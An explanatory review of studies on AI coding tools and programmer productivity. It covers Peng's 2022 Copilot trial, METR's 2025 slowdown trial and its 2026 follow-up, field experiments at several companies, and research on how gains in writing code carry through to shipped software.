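# Sida Peng's Copilot experiment and later evidence on AI and programmers' productivity

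## What the Copilot experiment measured, and the objections to it

Companies that buy AI coding tools and economists who forecast growth want to know how much the tools raise programmers' productivity. The most repeated estimate comes from a 2022 experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a set task in 55.8% less time than programmers without it. Sida Peng, the paper's first author, is an economist at Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing website GitHub. In 2022, Copilot suggested the next line or function as the programmer typed. Coding agents, which take a description of a task and then edit the files and run the tests themselves, have long since overtaken it.

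"Productivity" can refer to several different quantities. In 2022, Peng's team measured how fast programmers completed one assigned task. Other researchers have since timed programmers doing their own work, counted how much software teams ship, or tried to estimate what the extra software is worth. One of these quantities can rise without the others, so a later result that seems to refute Peng's may only measure something else.

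### The trial

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) report a randomized trial of Copilot that ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022. They advertised on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and sent 166 offers, which 95 programmers accepted. They randomly assigned 45 programmers to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it, so that the groups differed only by chance and by the tool. Most of the programmers came from India and Pakistan and were between 25 and 34 years old. They had an average of six years of coding experience and a median income between $10,000 and $19,000 a year.

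All participants had to write an HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server is the program that receives a browser's request for a web page and sends the page back. This one was described in the instructions as a toy, and participants did not have to deal with network traffic. Their code had to read a request as text and produce the right reply, which was the contents of a file if the file existed, or one of three error codes if the file was missing, the request was malformed or the request was of an unsupported kind. They started from a skeleton codebase with twelve automatic tests, which they could read but not change. Each participant was timed from opening a personal copy of the skeleton to the first submission that passed all twelve tests. Both groups could search the web as usual. The Copilot group also watched a one-minute video about the tool.

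Participants earned $160 for finishing within half an hour, $120 for finishing within an hour, and less for slower times, down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71.17 minutes on average and the other group 160.89, which gives the 55.8% reduction. The p-value was 0.0017, meaning that if Copilot made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than two trials out of a thousand. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%. Copilot had no clear effect on whether people finished. GitHub's *Research*, the September 2022 blog post announcing the result, gives completion rates of 78% with Copilot and 70% without it, a gap that chance could easily produce.

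The authors describe the Copilot group as "55.8% faster", which is easy to misread. Someone who needs 55.8% less time works at more than twice the speed. To compare studies it helps to convert everything into a speed multiple, the time without AI divided by the time with it. If r is the share of time saved, then

speed multiple = 1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.558, this gives 2.26. The ends of the confidence interval give about 1.3 and 9. The upper end is hard to believe, since it would mean the Copilot group averaged 18 minutes and the others 161. Even without it, the range is wide. The trial is good evidence that Copilot sped people up on this task, but its estimate of how much is very imprecise.

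### How firm the number is

Four participants, all in the group without Copilot, needed more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that their results are robust to dropping these four. The direction of the effect does hold, but its size must shrink. The 35 people in that group averaged 160.89 minutes, or about 5,630 minutes in total. Without the four slowest, the other 31 averaged at most 143 minutes. Compared with them, the Copilot group saved at most about 50% of the time, which makes it at most 2.0 times as fast. The pay scale may have contributed to the longest times. The advertisement had told applicants to expect about an hour's work, and past 150 minutes the fee stayed at $20 however long they took, so participants who were already late had little reason to hurry.

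A more awkward problem is that the averages cover only finishers, 35 in each group. They leave out ten people with Copilot and fifteen without it, and these people were not a random subset. If the fifteen were mostly slow programmers who gave up as the fee shrank, the group without Copilot looks faster than it really was, and 55.8% is too low. But the figure is too high if some of the ten gave up because Copilot's suggestions had misled them. Peng and colleagues could have avoided this problem by counting every non-finisher as slower than every finisher and comparing the medians of the full groups of 45 and 50, but they do not report that comparison.

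Usage logs also showed that five people in the Copilot group never completed the sign-up and started work without the tool. Counting them in the group they were randomly assigned to is the right practice, and if anything it makes Copilot's effect look smaller than it was for the people who used it. The job advertisement may have made the effect look larger, because it named Copilot and mentioned working "with or without" AI help, so the people without it knew that others had it. Whether this slowed anyone down is guesswork. When asked afterwards, both groups guessed that Copilot's benefit was about 35%, less than the experiment measured.

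The trial's best-known secondary finding is that less experienced programmers gain more, and in their abstract the authors present such differences as promising for people who want to move into software careers. But the p-value for experience is 0.063, above the customary threshold of 0.05. The authors also tested eight characteristics at once, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one falling below 0.05 by luck would be about a third. Age and daily hours of programming did fall below it, but neither result would survive a standard correction for the number of tests. With 70 finishers, the trial was too small to establish which kinds of programmers gain more.

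Three of the four researchers worked for companies that sell Copilot: Peng for Microsoft, and Eirini Kalliamvakou and Peter Cihon for GitHub. The fourth, Mert Demirer, was at MIT. Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, dismissed the paper for this reason in a short note, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. That seems too quick, because a computer logged the times and a test suite determined when the work was complete, so the researchers had little opportunity to influence individual results. They could influence the outcome much more through their choice of task, and a company has more reason to publish a flattering result than an embarrassing one. Kokotajlo (2022), who shared GitHub's announcement on the forum LessWrong the day after it came out, listed publication bias and the easiness of the task in *Linkpost* among the reasons to wait for many more independent experiments.

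### An easy task for Copilot

The objection to the task itself appeared in the comments under that post, where Erich Grunewald wrote that he expected the result to be an upper bound on what Copilot could do for productivity. His argument has four premises:

1. An HTTP server is a common, clearly defined program, and the web is full of examples.
2. JavaScript is a popular language, so Copilot's training data contained a great deal of it.
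3. Copilot helps more with building something from the ground up than with changing something that exists.
4. Most programmers spend most days extending, modifying and fixing existing code, which takes more reading and thinking and less typing.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two. Another commenter, Tao Lin, reported getting far more value from Copilot on JavaScript HTTP servers than on other programs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite Peng's trial as an example of an artificial task. They say it doesn't represent most software work and think its similarity to the training data may give the AI an unfair advantage.

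The third premise is weaker. Julian Bradshaw replied to Grunewald that in his experience the reverse was true. He found that Copilot did best when extending a file, because it could predict from the existing code, and made strange suggestions when it started from nothing. He also thought the distinction between the two was muddled, since much of the benefit came from small completions, such as the rest of a loop, that occur in any kind of work. Grunewald answered that he meant the number of lines a programmer writes per hour of labour. This is a better premise, because it doesn't depend on how well Copilot handles existing code. Autocomplete saves typing. If, for illustration, writing code fills a third of a programmer's day, and Copilot cuts that third by 55.8% while reading and thinking take as long as before, the whole day's work takes about 19% less time, which makes the programmer about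 1.2 times as fast.

Google's researchers came closest to testing this. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) looked for a task similar to Peng's that would resemble their engineers' normal work. They chose adding a message-logging service to an existing piece of code, ten files and 474 lines long, that the participants had never seen. The 96 Google engineers who took part had to find their way around the code, edit it, update the build and test files, and get all the tests to pass. Those with AI needed about 21% less time, a speed multiple of roughly 1.3, again with a wide confidence interval.

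That is the kind of drop Grunewald's argument predicts. It is not a clean test, because the people and tools differed as well as the task. Google studied its own salaried engineers using three of its own AI features, rather than Upwork freelancers using Copilot. Google, too, was testing its own product. The two trials don't strictly contradict each other, since 21% is the bottom of Peng's interval. In both, people who spend more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI, although Google's result on this point was not statistically significant.

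Peng and colleagues chose a standard exercise because programmers' output is hard to measure, and giving everyone the same task keeps differences in difficulty from affecting their times. That is a fair reason, but the choice improved precision less than one might hope. Programmers differ a great deal even on the same task, and the confidence interval for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied one standardized task rather than collaboration on large projects, and that the benefit may vary across tasks and programming languages. In the same discussion, though, they considered what the figure would mean for GDP.

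The people who repeated the number mostly left out its limits. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, call it the most-repeated productivity figure in all the material they collected. They also find that every later attempt to extend it to a broader population produced a smaller effect. Field experiments at three companies, for example, found an effect roughly half as large. By 2024 GitHub was writing that Copilot had helped developers code "up to 55% faster", without mentioning the toy server, though the words "up to" are close to what Grunewald had said.

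The objection largely succeeds, and it makes 2.26 a plausible ceiling for how much the autocomplete of 2022 sped up ordinary programming, but not for later tools. A coding agent reads the existing code, makes the changes and runs the tests, so it can save time on parts of the job that autocomplete didn't help with. Michels and colleagues note that the studies in this literature span several generations of AI models, and that none of them varies the model while holding the programmers' experience and the difficulty of the task constant.

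### Fast code and good code

The clock stopped as soon as the code for the toy server passed twelve tests. Participants could see the tests and earned more for passing them sooner, but they had no incentive to write code that another programmer could read or safely change later. Code can pass its tests and still be insecure, slow or hard to maintain. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine quality and that Copilot could affect it either way. It might suggest better code than the programmer would have written, or the programmer might pay less attention.

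GitHub had said in its 2022 announcement that it was looking into code quality. In GitHub's *Research* (2023), 85% of the developers it asked said they felt more confident in the quality of their code with Copilot and its chat feature. Confidence is weak evidence of quality, and in 2024 the company ran a trial, with Peng helping on the design and statistics. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and asked them to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews. It received valid submissions from 104 people with Copilot and 98 without. Those with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests. Other participants then reviewed the code line by line without knowing whether its author had used Copilot. They found one error per 18.2 lines in the Copilot group's code and one per 16.0 lines in the other group's, and they were 5% more likely to approve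 the Copilot group's submissions.

In Computing's news report on the reaction, *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?*, the Romania-based developer Dan Cîmpianu, who admits to a bias against AI hype, objects to nearly all of this. He argues that the task was again a basic one that the training data probably covered well, and that the "errors" were mostly matters of style. He is right about the errors, because GitHub defined an error as anything that makes code harder to understand, such as inconsistent naming or excessive whitespace, and expressly excluded mistakes that stop the code from working. The submissions were about 85 lines long, so the difference GitHub reported comes to 0.7 style faults per submission.

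Cîmpianu also noticed that GitHub reported too few reviews. Ten reviews for each of 202 submissions would make 2,020, but GitHub counted 1,293. At ten or more per submission, those could cover at most 129 submissions, and GitHub does not explain which ones. The same post describes the reviewers as "the 25 developers" whose code passed all ten tests. If only 25 people had passed, a 53.2% advantage could easily be due to chance, yet GitHub gives a p-value below 0.01. Presumably more people passed and only 25 of them reviewed code, but readers cannot check this.

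Even after these objections, the trial offers modest evidence that Copilot helped people get simple code working, and no sign that it made such code worse. GitHub published no completion times for the trial, so it cannot show that the same people both worked faster and wrote better code.

More recent evidence bears on whether a programming task should count as finished once the code passes its tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that uses automatic tests to judge AI solutions. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests (code changes submitted for review and merging into the project), about nine in ten of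 which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. To check how strict they were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR measured the AI against 68% instead of 100%.

Even on that more lenient scale, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some violated the project's coding standards, and some broke other parts of the program. Others did not properly fix the intended problem, and the tests did not catch this.

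The AI models in METR's experiment worked alone and had one attempt, with no feedback, whereas a programmer using Copilot can read a suggestion before accepting it. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The finding therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the Copilot group's code in 2022 was bad. But it does show that a project's maintainers can require much more of code than that it pass the tests, and Peng stopped timing programmers once their code passed.

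If bringing the server up to a maintainer's standard had taken each group another hour, the averages would have been 131 minutes with Copilot and 221 without. The saving would have fallen from 55.8% to 41%, and the speed multiple to 1.7. For the advantage to disappear, the Copilot group's code would have needed an hour and a half more repair than the other group's. That seems unlikely for a toy server, and nothing in GitHub's 2024 trial, for all its faults, suggests otherwise. An extra hour and a half of repair is much easier to imagine in a large codebase with demanding reviewers.

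## Why METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in large codebases with demanding reviewers and found that AI made programmers slower. For the trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to well-known open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code. The developers typically had more than a decade of experience as software engineers and had worked on their project for an average of five years.

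Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that would take much more than two hours. They estimated how long each job would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly assigned each job, with even odds, to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an early coding agent, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

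The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which means developers worked at 0.84 times their speed without it (0.72 to 0.98).

The 19% is not the raw difference between the averages, which was 34%. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

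log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was not. F is the developer's advance estimate of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty, and ε is everything else that affects the time. The logarithms make the effect a percentage instead of a fixed number of minutes. For tasks of equal estimated difficulty, allowing AI changes the time by a proportion of exp(β) − 1, which the trial estimated at 0.19, a 19% increase.

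The slowdown holds up under most of the obvious checks. On the tasks with usable recordings, it is 25% when measured by video length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. Some tasks had not been through review when the study ended, but even under extreme assumptions about how long their review would have taken, the estimate stays between 14% and 23%. Still, the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero, and the result might have been different with another sixteen developers.

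Hardly anyone predicted the slowdown. METR described the trial's design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time developers took by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. None of the machine-learning experts forecast a slowdown.

### The two trials side by side

| | Copilot trial, 2022 | METR trial, 2025 |
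|---|---|---|
| Task | One toy web server, the same for everyone | 246 real fixes and features, chosen by the developers |
| Familiarity with the code | None: a small skeleton, new to all | Five years on the project, on average |
| Programming experience | Six years on average | Typically over ten years |
| AI tool | Copilot autocomplete | Any; mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| What chance decided | Which people got AI | Which tasks allowed AI |
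| Standard for "done" | Twelve visible tests passed | Good enough for the developer and, usually, a reviewer |
| Pay | $20 to $160, more for speed | $150 an hour |
| Timing | Logged by computer | Reported by the developer, checked against recordings |
| Speed multiple | 2.26 (about 1.3 to 9) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |

Because METR's trial assigned tasks instead of people, each developer worked under both conditions, and a slow developer raised the average time in both. In the Copilot trial, a few slow people could distort one group's average.

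Pay is one possible explanation, since Peng and colleagues rewarded speed and METR paid by the hour. METR considered bonuses for finished tasks but decided against them because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards. Hourly pay may well have made everyone less hurried, but the rate was the same with and without AI, so it could only have caused a slowdown if it made developers dawdle more when they had AI. The recordings do show somewhat more idle time on tasks done with AI, and one developer admitted to spending time on Twitter while the AI generated code.

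### Why the AI cost time

The slowdown is puzzling because developers who noticed that the AI made them slower could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other nine.

The first of the five explains why people carried on: they thought the AI was helping. The other four concern why it wasn't.

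The explanation for the slowdown with the best evidence is developers' familiarity with their tasks. Before learning whether they could use AI on a task, developers rated how well they knew that kind of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. Some found it very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points, such as when a programmer saves a change to the project's history), estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

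The evidence that the projects' size and complexity contributed to the slowdown is weaker. It consists mostly of complaints that the AI changed unrelated parts of the code, and of gains found in earlier trials on small programs. A related cause is that developers relied on knowledge nobody had written down. One developer knew what data would pass through a piece of code, and so knew that an odd-looking line had to stay to keep older material working. The model didn't have this information, and the developer found it very hard to explain in a prompt.

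Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. In the recordings that METR analysed in detail, developers spent about 9% of their time on tasks that allowed AI checking and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 15 minutes, or most of the extra 19. This doesn't count the time spent writing prompts or the time saved on typing.

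Three of these causes were missing from the Copilot trial. Nobody had years of experience with the skeleton code, the program was tiny, and everything a participant needed to know fitted into a comment at the top of a file. Over-optimism was missing too, since participants underestimated how much Copilot sped them up. Copilot's suggestions in 2022 were no doubt often wrong, but errors mattered little because twelve tests could expose them immediately and no reviewer had to approve the code.

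Becker and colleagues rightly call this analysis speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to compare many subgroups reliably. It still counts against the popular objection that the developers slowed down because they were new to Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, but those developers slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI, but one person is too few to show whether long practice would have reversed the result.

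The experience of one participant, the maintainer of jsdom, illustrates the causes. The project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and runs to just over a million lines. The maintainer had been in charge since 2012 and did 19 tasks for the study, nine of them with AI allowed. One was to write a large number of tests for known bugs. The agent kept ignoring the conventions of the many example tests in neighbouring folders, and it invented new test cases instead of reproducing the ones users had reported. After the maintainer had reworded the prompt many times, it would write three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong, and the maintainer had to start a new session. The task took 4 hours 20 minutes, against an estimate of one hour. It might have taken even longer by hand, and the maintainer also misjudged tasks done without AI, so only the average over many tasks is good evidence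 of AI's effect.

Jsdom also complicates Erich Grunewald's point that plentiful training data made the toy server easy for Copilot. The web has plenty of material about web standards too, but here it did harm. When asked to implement a newer feature of CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, Google's Gemini added a numbered constant of a kind that only older features have, and gave reasons for keeping it when the maintainer objected. The model had been trained on a lot of similar code, but the pattern in that code didn't apply to the new feature.

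### Can both results be right?

Becker and colleagues write that their findings are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and Peng's task, a toy server, was both. They also caution that their trial does not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or people in other fields. Nor does it show that better ways of using the same tools would have failed, or that later models would slow down these same developers.

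Neither trial can show why their results differ, because the trials differ in almost every row of the table. Only the tool can be partly ruled out as the cause, since METR's developers had much stronger AI than Copilot's users did in 2022 and still gained less. Google's speed multiple of about 1.3, on realistic code that was new to its engineers, falls between the two trials' results. That would make equal sense whether familiarity with the code or the size of the codebase matters most. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the same developers the same tool and compare its effect in their own project with its effect in a stranger's project of similar size.

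### Feeling faster

The developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, although it had actually slowed them down. Participants in the Copilot trial instead underestimated their speedup, guessing it was 35%.

People in both trials made fairly similar guesses, that AI had given them a moderate boost. Their errors went in opposite directions because the measured effects were far apart. Peng's control group had seen only a one-minute video of Copilot, yet guessed the same as the people who had used it. It seems likely that people were mostly reporting their general opinion of AI tools, and that using one for an hour or even weeks did little to correct it.

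Working with AI can also be more pleasant without being quicker. In METR's recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some said this took less effort, while others noticed no difference. The jsdom maintainer enjoyed turning repetitive work into a game of getting the agent to do everything, but did not think it was faster. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which was reasonable if they valued the ease, even if the work took longer. A tool's popularity and its users' estimates are therefore no substitute for timing the work. This also applies to the gains that 349 technical workers reported to METR in 2026, which METR itself treats with some scepticism.

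The developers were much better at judging which tasks suited AI. The more time they had predicted AI would save on a task, the smaller the slowdown, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings. This later mattered for METR's next trial.

### How the slowdown has dated

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Its 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the team had lost confidence in the data by February 2026.

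The raw results suggest a speed-up. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). That means they worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, respectively. Both intervals include no effect, and the one for the returning developers slightly overlaps with the interval from the first trial.

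METR thinks these figures are probably too low, mainly because of selection effects, which distort results when the people or tasks in a study are unrepresentative. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse, so if they were even partly right, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

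Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the other nine show no effect. METR had found in the first trial that developers can tell which tasks suit AI, so the tasks they held back were probably ones where it would have helped.

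The study lost more tasks after random assignment because some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI. One developer finished none of them. If people gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks made working without AI look quicker than it is.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by declining to take part. METR believes that rising expectations of AI did more to drive people away, but the pay cut makes the two trials harder to compare. The ten who returned at the lower rate may differ from the six who didn't, so the change from 19% slower to 18% faster can't be taken as a measure of how much AI improved over that period.

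It is also hard to say how long a job took when a developer starts an agent and works on something else while it runs. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slow, but leaving it out requires the developer to remember many short interruptions accurately. The first trial mostly avoided this problem because people tended to sit and watch a single agent. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so jobs that took the same time did not always produce comparable work.

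METR thinks AI likely sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. That seems about right. The 19% slowdown is still a good measurement of how early-2025 tools affected developers who knew their code extremely well, but it is a poor guide to how today's tools would affect them.

One alternative METR considered was Peng's simpler design, in which everyone does the same task. METR tried a version of it in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight,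 which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

The pilot used a fixed task, so participants could not hold back the work that suits AI best, and none of them had to work without AI. However, its figure of 1.8 compares one AI model with another, and Opus 4.6 is itself far more capable than the models in the 2025 trial. Because the pilot had no group working without AI, its result cannot be compared with Peng's 2.26 or METR's earlier 0.84.

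## How much faster coding becomes shipped software

Counting what programmers produce in a week, instead of timing their tasks, avoids some of the problems that spoiled METR's second trial. Nobody has to list jobs in advance, and it doesn't matter if someone works on something else while an agent runs. Weekly output is also closer to what companies want to know: whether they get more software.

### More tasks in the same week

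The best experimental evidence of this kind comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), in which Cui, Demirer, Peng and colleagues analysed randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, each company gave some of its developers access to Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, before the others. At Microsoft only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and at all three companies 30% to 40% never tried it. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on developers who took up Copilot because their company had offered it. They found that it increased the number of pull requests these developers completed each week by an estimated 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

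The estimates for the individual companies are much less certain: 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates, so nearly two-thirds of it comes from Microsoft, which sells Copilot. It leaves out an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative, though extremely imprecise, and including it lowers the combined figure to 21%.

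Less experienced staff seemed to gain more. At Microsoft, the only company with data on this, pull requests rose by 39% among developers with shorter service and by 13% among those with longer service. Junior developers gained 40% and senior ones 7%. Cui and colleagues highlight the pattern in their abstract, but neither difference is statistically significant. Peng's trial also suggested that less experienced developers gained more, so the pattern is somewhat more believable than it would be from either study alone.

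Comparing the 26% with the earlier trials requires converting extra output into time saved. A programmer who finishes 126 tasks in the time 100 used to take spends about 21% less time on each, a speed multiple of 1.26. Peng's 55.8% saving in time, converted the other way, is 126% more output. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap across many kinds of work, with gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments.

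Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap, that Copilot suits some tasks less well than others and that coding is only part of a developer's job. The second, which was also an objection to Peng's trial, would explain the whole gap if developers spent 37% of their working time writing code, but Cui and colleagues don't measure that share.

Pull requests are easy to count but are an imperfect measure of output, since one may correct a typo and another may add a major feature. Before the trials, Microsoft's developers completed 0.86 a week and Accenture's 0.13, largely because Accenture's changes go into clients' live systems and have to pass more checks. Comparing developers only with others at the same company accounts for that difference, but the count would still be inflated if Copilot led people to split their work into smaller pull requests. The count can also miss a gain, since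 a developer may spend the time saved on design or on helping colleagues.

The evidence on quality is mixed too. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the changes from developers who used Copilot, but at Accenture, a smaller share of those developers' attempts to compile their code succeeded.

### From commits to releases

Mert Demirer, who worked on both Peng's 2022 trial and the field experiments, has since studied how much of the gain in coding carries through to later stages of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's confidential records of who used Copilot. They distinguish three successive generations of tools: autocomplete; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently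 and submit a pull request.

The developers chose when to adopt these tools, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many people who appear not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. They compared how much each person's weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

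This method can overstate a tool's effect because people may adopt the tool just as they start a big project, when their output would have risen anyway, and matching on past activity can't account for their plans. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the method to Docker, a tool without AI that packages software to run on any machine. Adopters of Docker made 23% more commits (saved units of code change) in the long run. Even if all of that increase is bias, most of AI's measured effect on commits remains. Docker's effects were also much smaller than AI's at every other stage.

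They also cite the field experiments as support, saying these found similar gains from autocomplete, but the estimates match only loosely. Commits rose by 36% in the GitHub data and 14% in the field experiments, while pull requests rose by 11% and 26%, respectively. The field experiments, which were randomized, therefore show no sign of the gain shrinking between commits and pull requests, although they are too imprecise to rule that out.

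The table gives the increases for each tool alone, followed by the cumulative effect of adopting all three generations.

| Increase in | Autocomplete alone | Interactive agents alone | Autonomous agents alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
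| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Autocomplete increases commits by about 40%, and the cumulative increase reaches 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents too. With all three kinds of tool, the increase is only 50% for projects and 30% for releases, the versions of a program issued for people to use. These totals are essentially sums of separate estimates from different people in different years, not measurements of one group of developers followed through all three generations.

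The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage gain, so it also doesn't mean that the developers as a group produced 180% more commits. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. This matters because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active.

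It could also explain some of the drop between commits and releases. Most developers had issued no release in the weeks before adoption, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave them out of the release estimate. Those who remained were probably more active than average, and active developers gain less. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the gains shrink in much the same way among developers at every level of activity.

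Released software may still go unused, so Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025's agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new Android apps recovered modestly after years of decline. But total use of each month's new apps and extensions over their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so the researchers measured use of iPhone apps by the number of ratings. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

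The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for new apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. They also argue that the figures rule out the main ways in which the extra apps could have benefited consumers. That claim is too strong, because an app can be very valuable to a few people who never rate it, and three months is a short time for an app to find an audience. The stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

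### Why the gain shrinks

If a team writes twice as much code but has the same people to review it, it may not ship twice as much software. Demirer and colleagues turn this idea into a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model gives the pass-through, meaning how much of a gain at one stage survives to the next. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of A, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

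[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in the previous stage's output raises the next stage's by 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human effort at the next. When σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a shortage of reviewers. When σ is below 1, code and reviewers are both needed, and as it approaches 0, extra code becomes useless without extra reviewing. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten to suit the formula.

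Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. For illustration, let θ be 0.5 and let A be 2.26, the speed multiple from Peng's trial:

1. A^ρ is 2.26^(−3), or about 0.087.
2. The expression in square brackets is 0.5 × 0.087 + 0.5, or about 0.543.
3. Raising this to the power −1/3 gives about 1.23.

A 126% gain in coding thus becomes a gain of about 23% at the next stage. Putting 1.23 back into the formula as the new A gives 1.09, so only 9% is left two stages later. If coding became infinitely fast, A^ρ would fall to zero and the result would be 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Even unlimited coding speed would therefore yield only 26% more at the next stage, and Peng's speed-up already delivers most of that. (It is a coincidence that the field experiments also found 26%.)

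These results depend heavily on θ and σ. Demirer and colleagues estimate that θ is about 0.75. With that value, the gain is 47% after one stage and 27% after two, and unlimited coding speed would yield a 59% gain at the next stage. If θ is 0.5 but σ is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the gain from unlimited coding speed rises from 26% to 100%.

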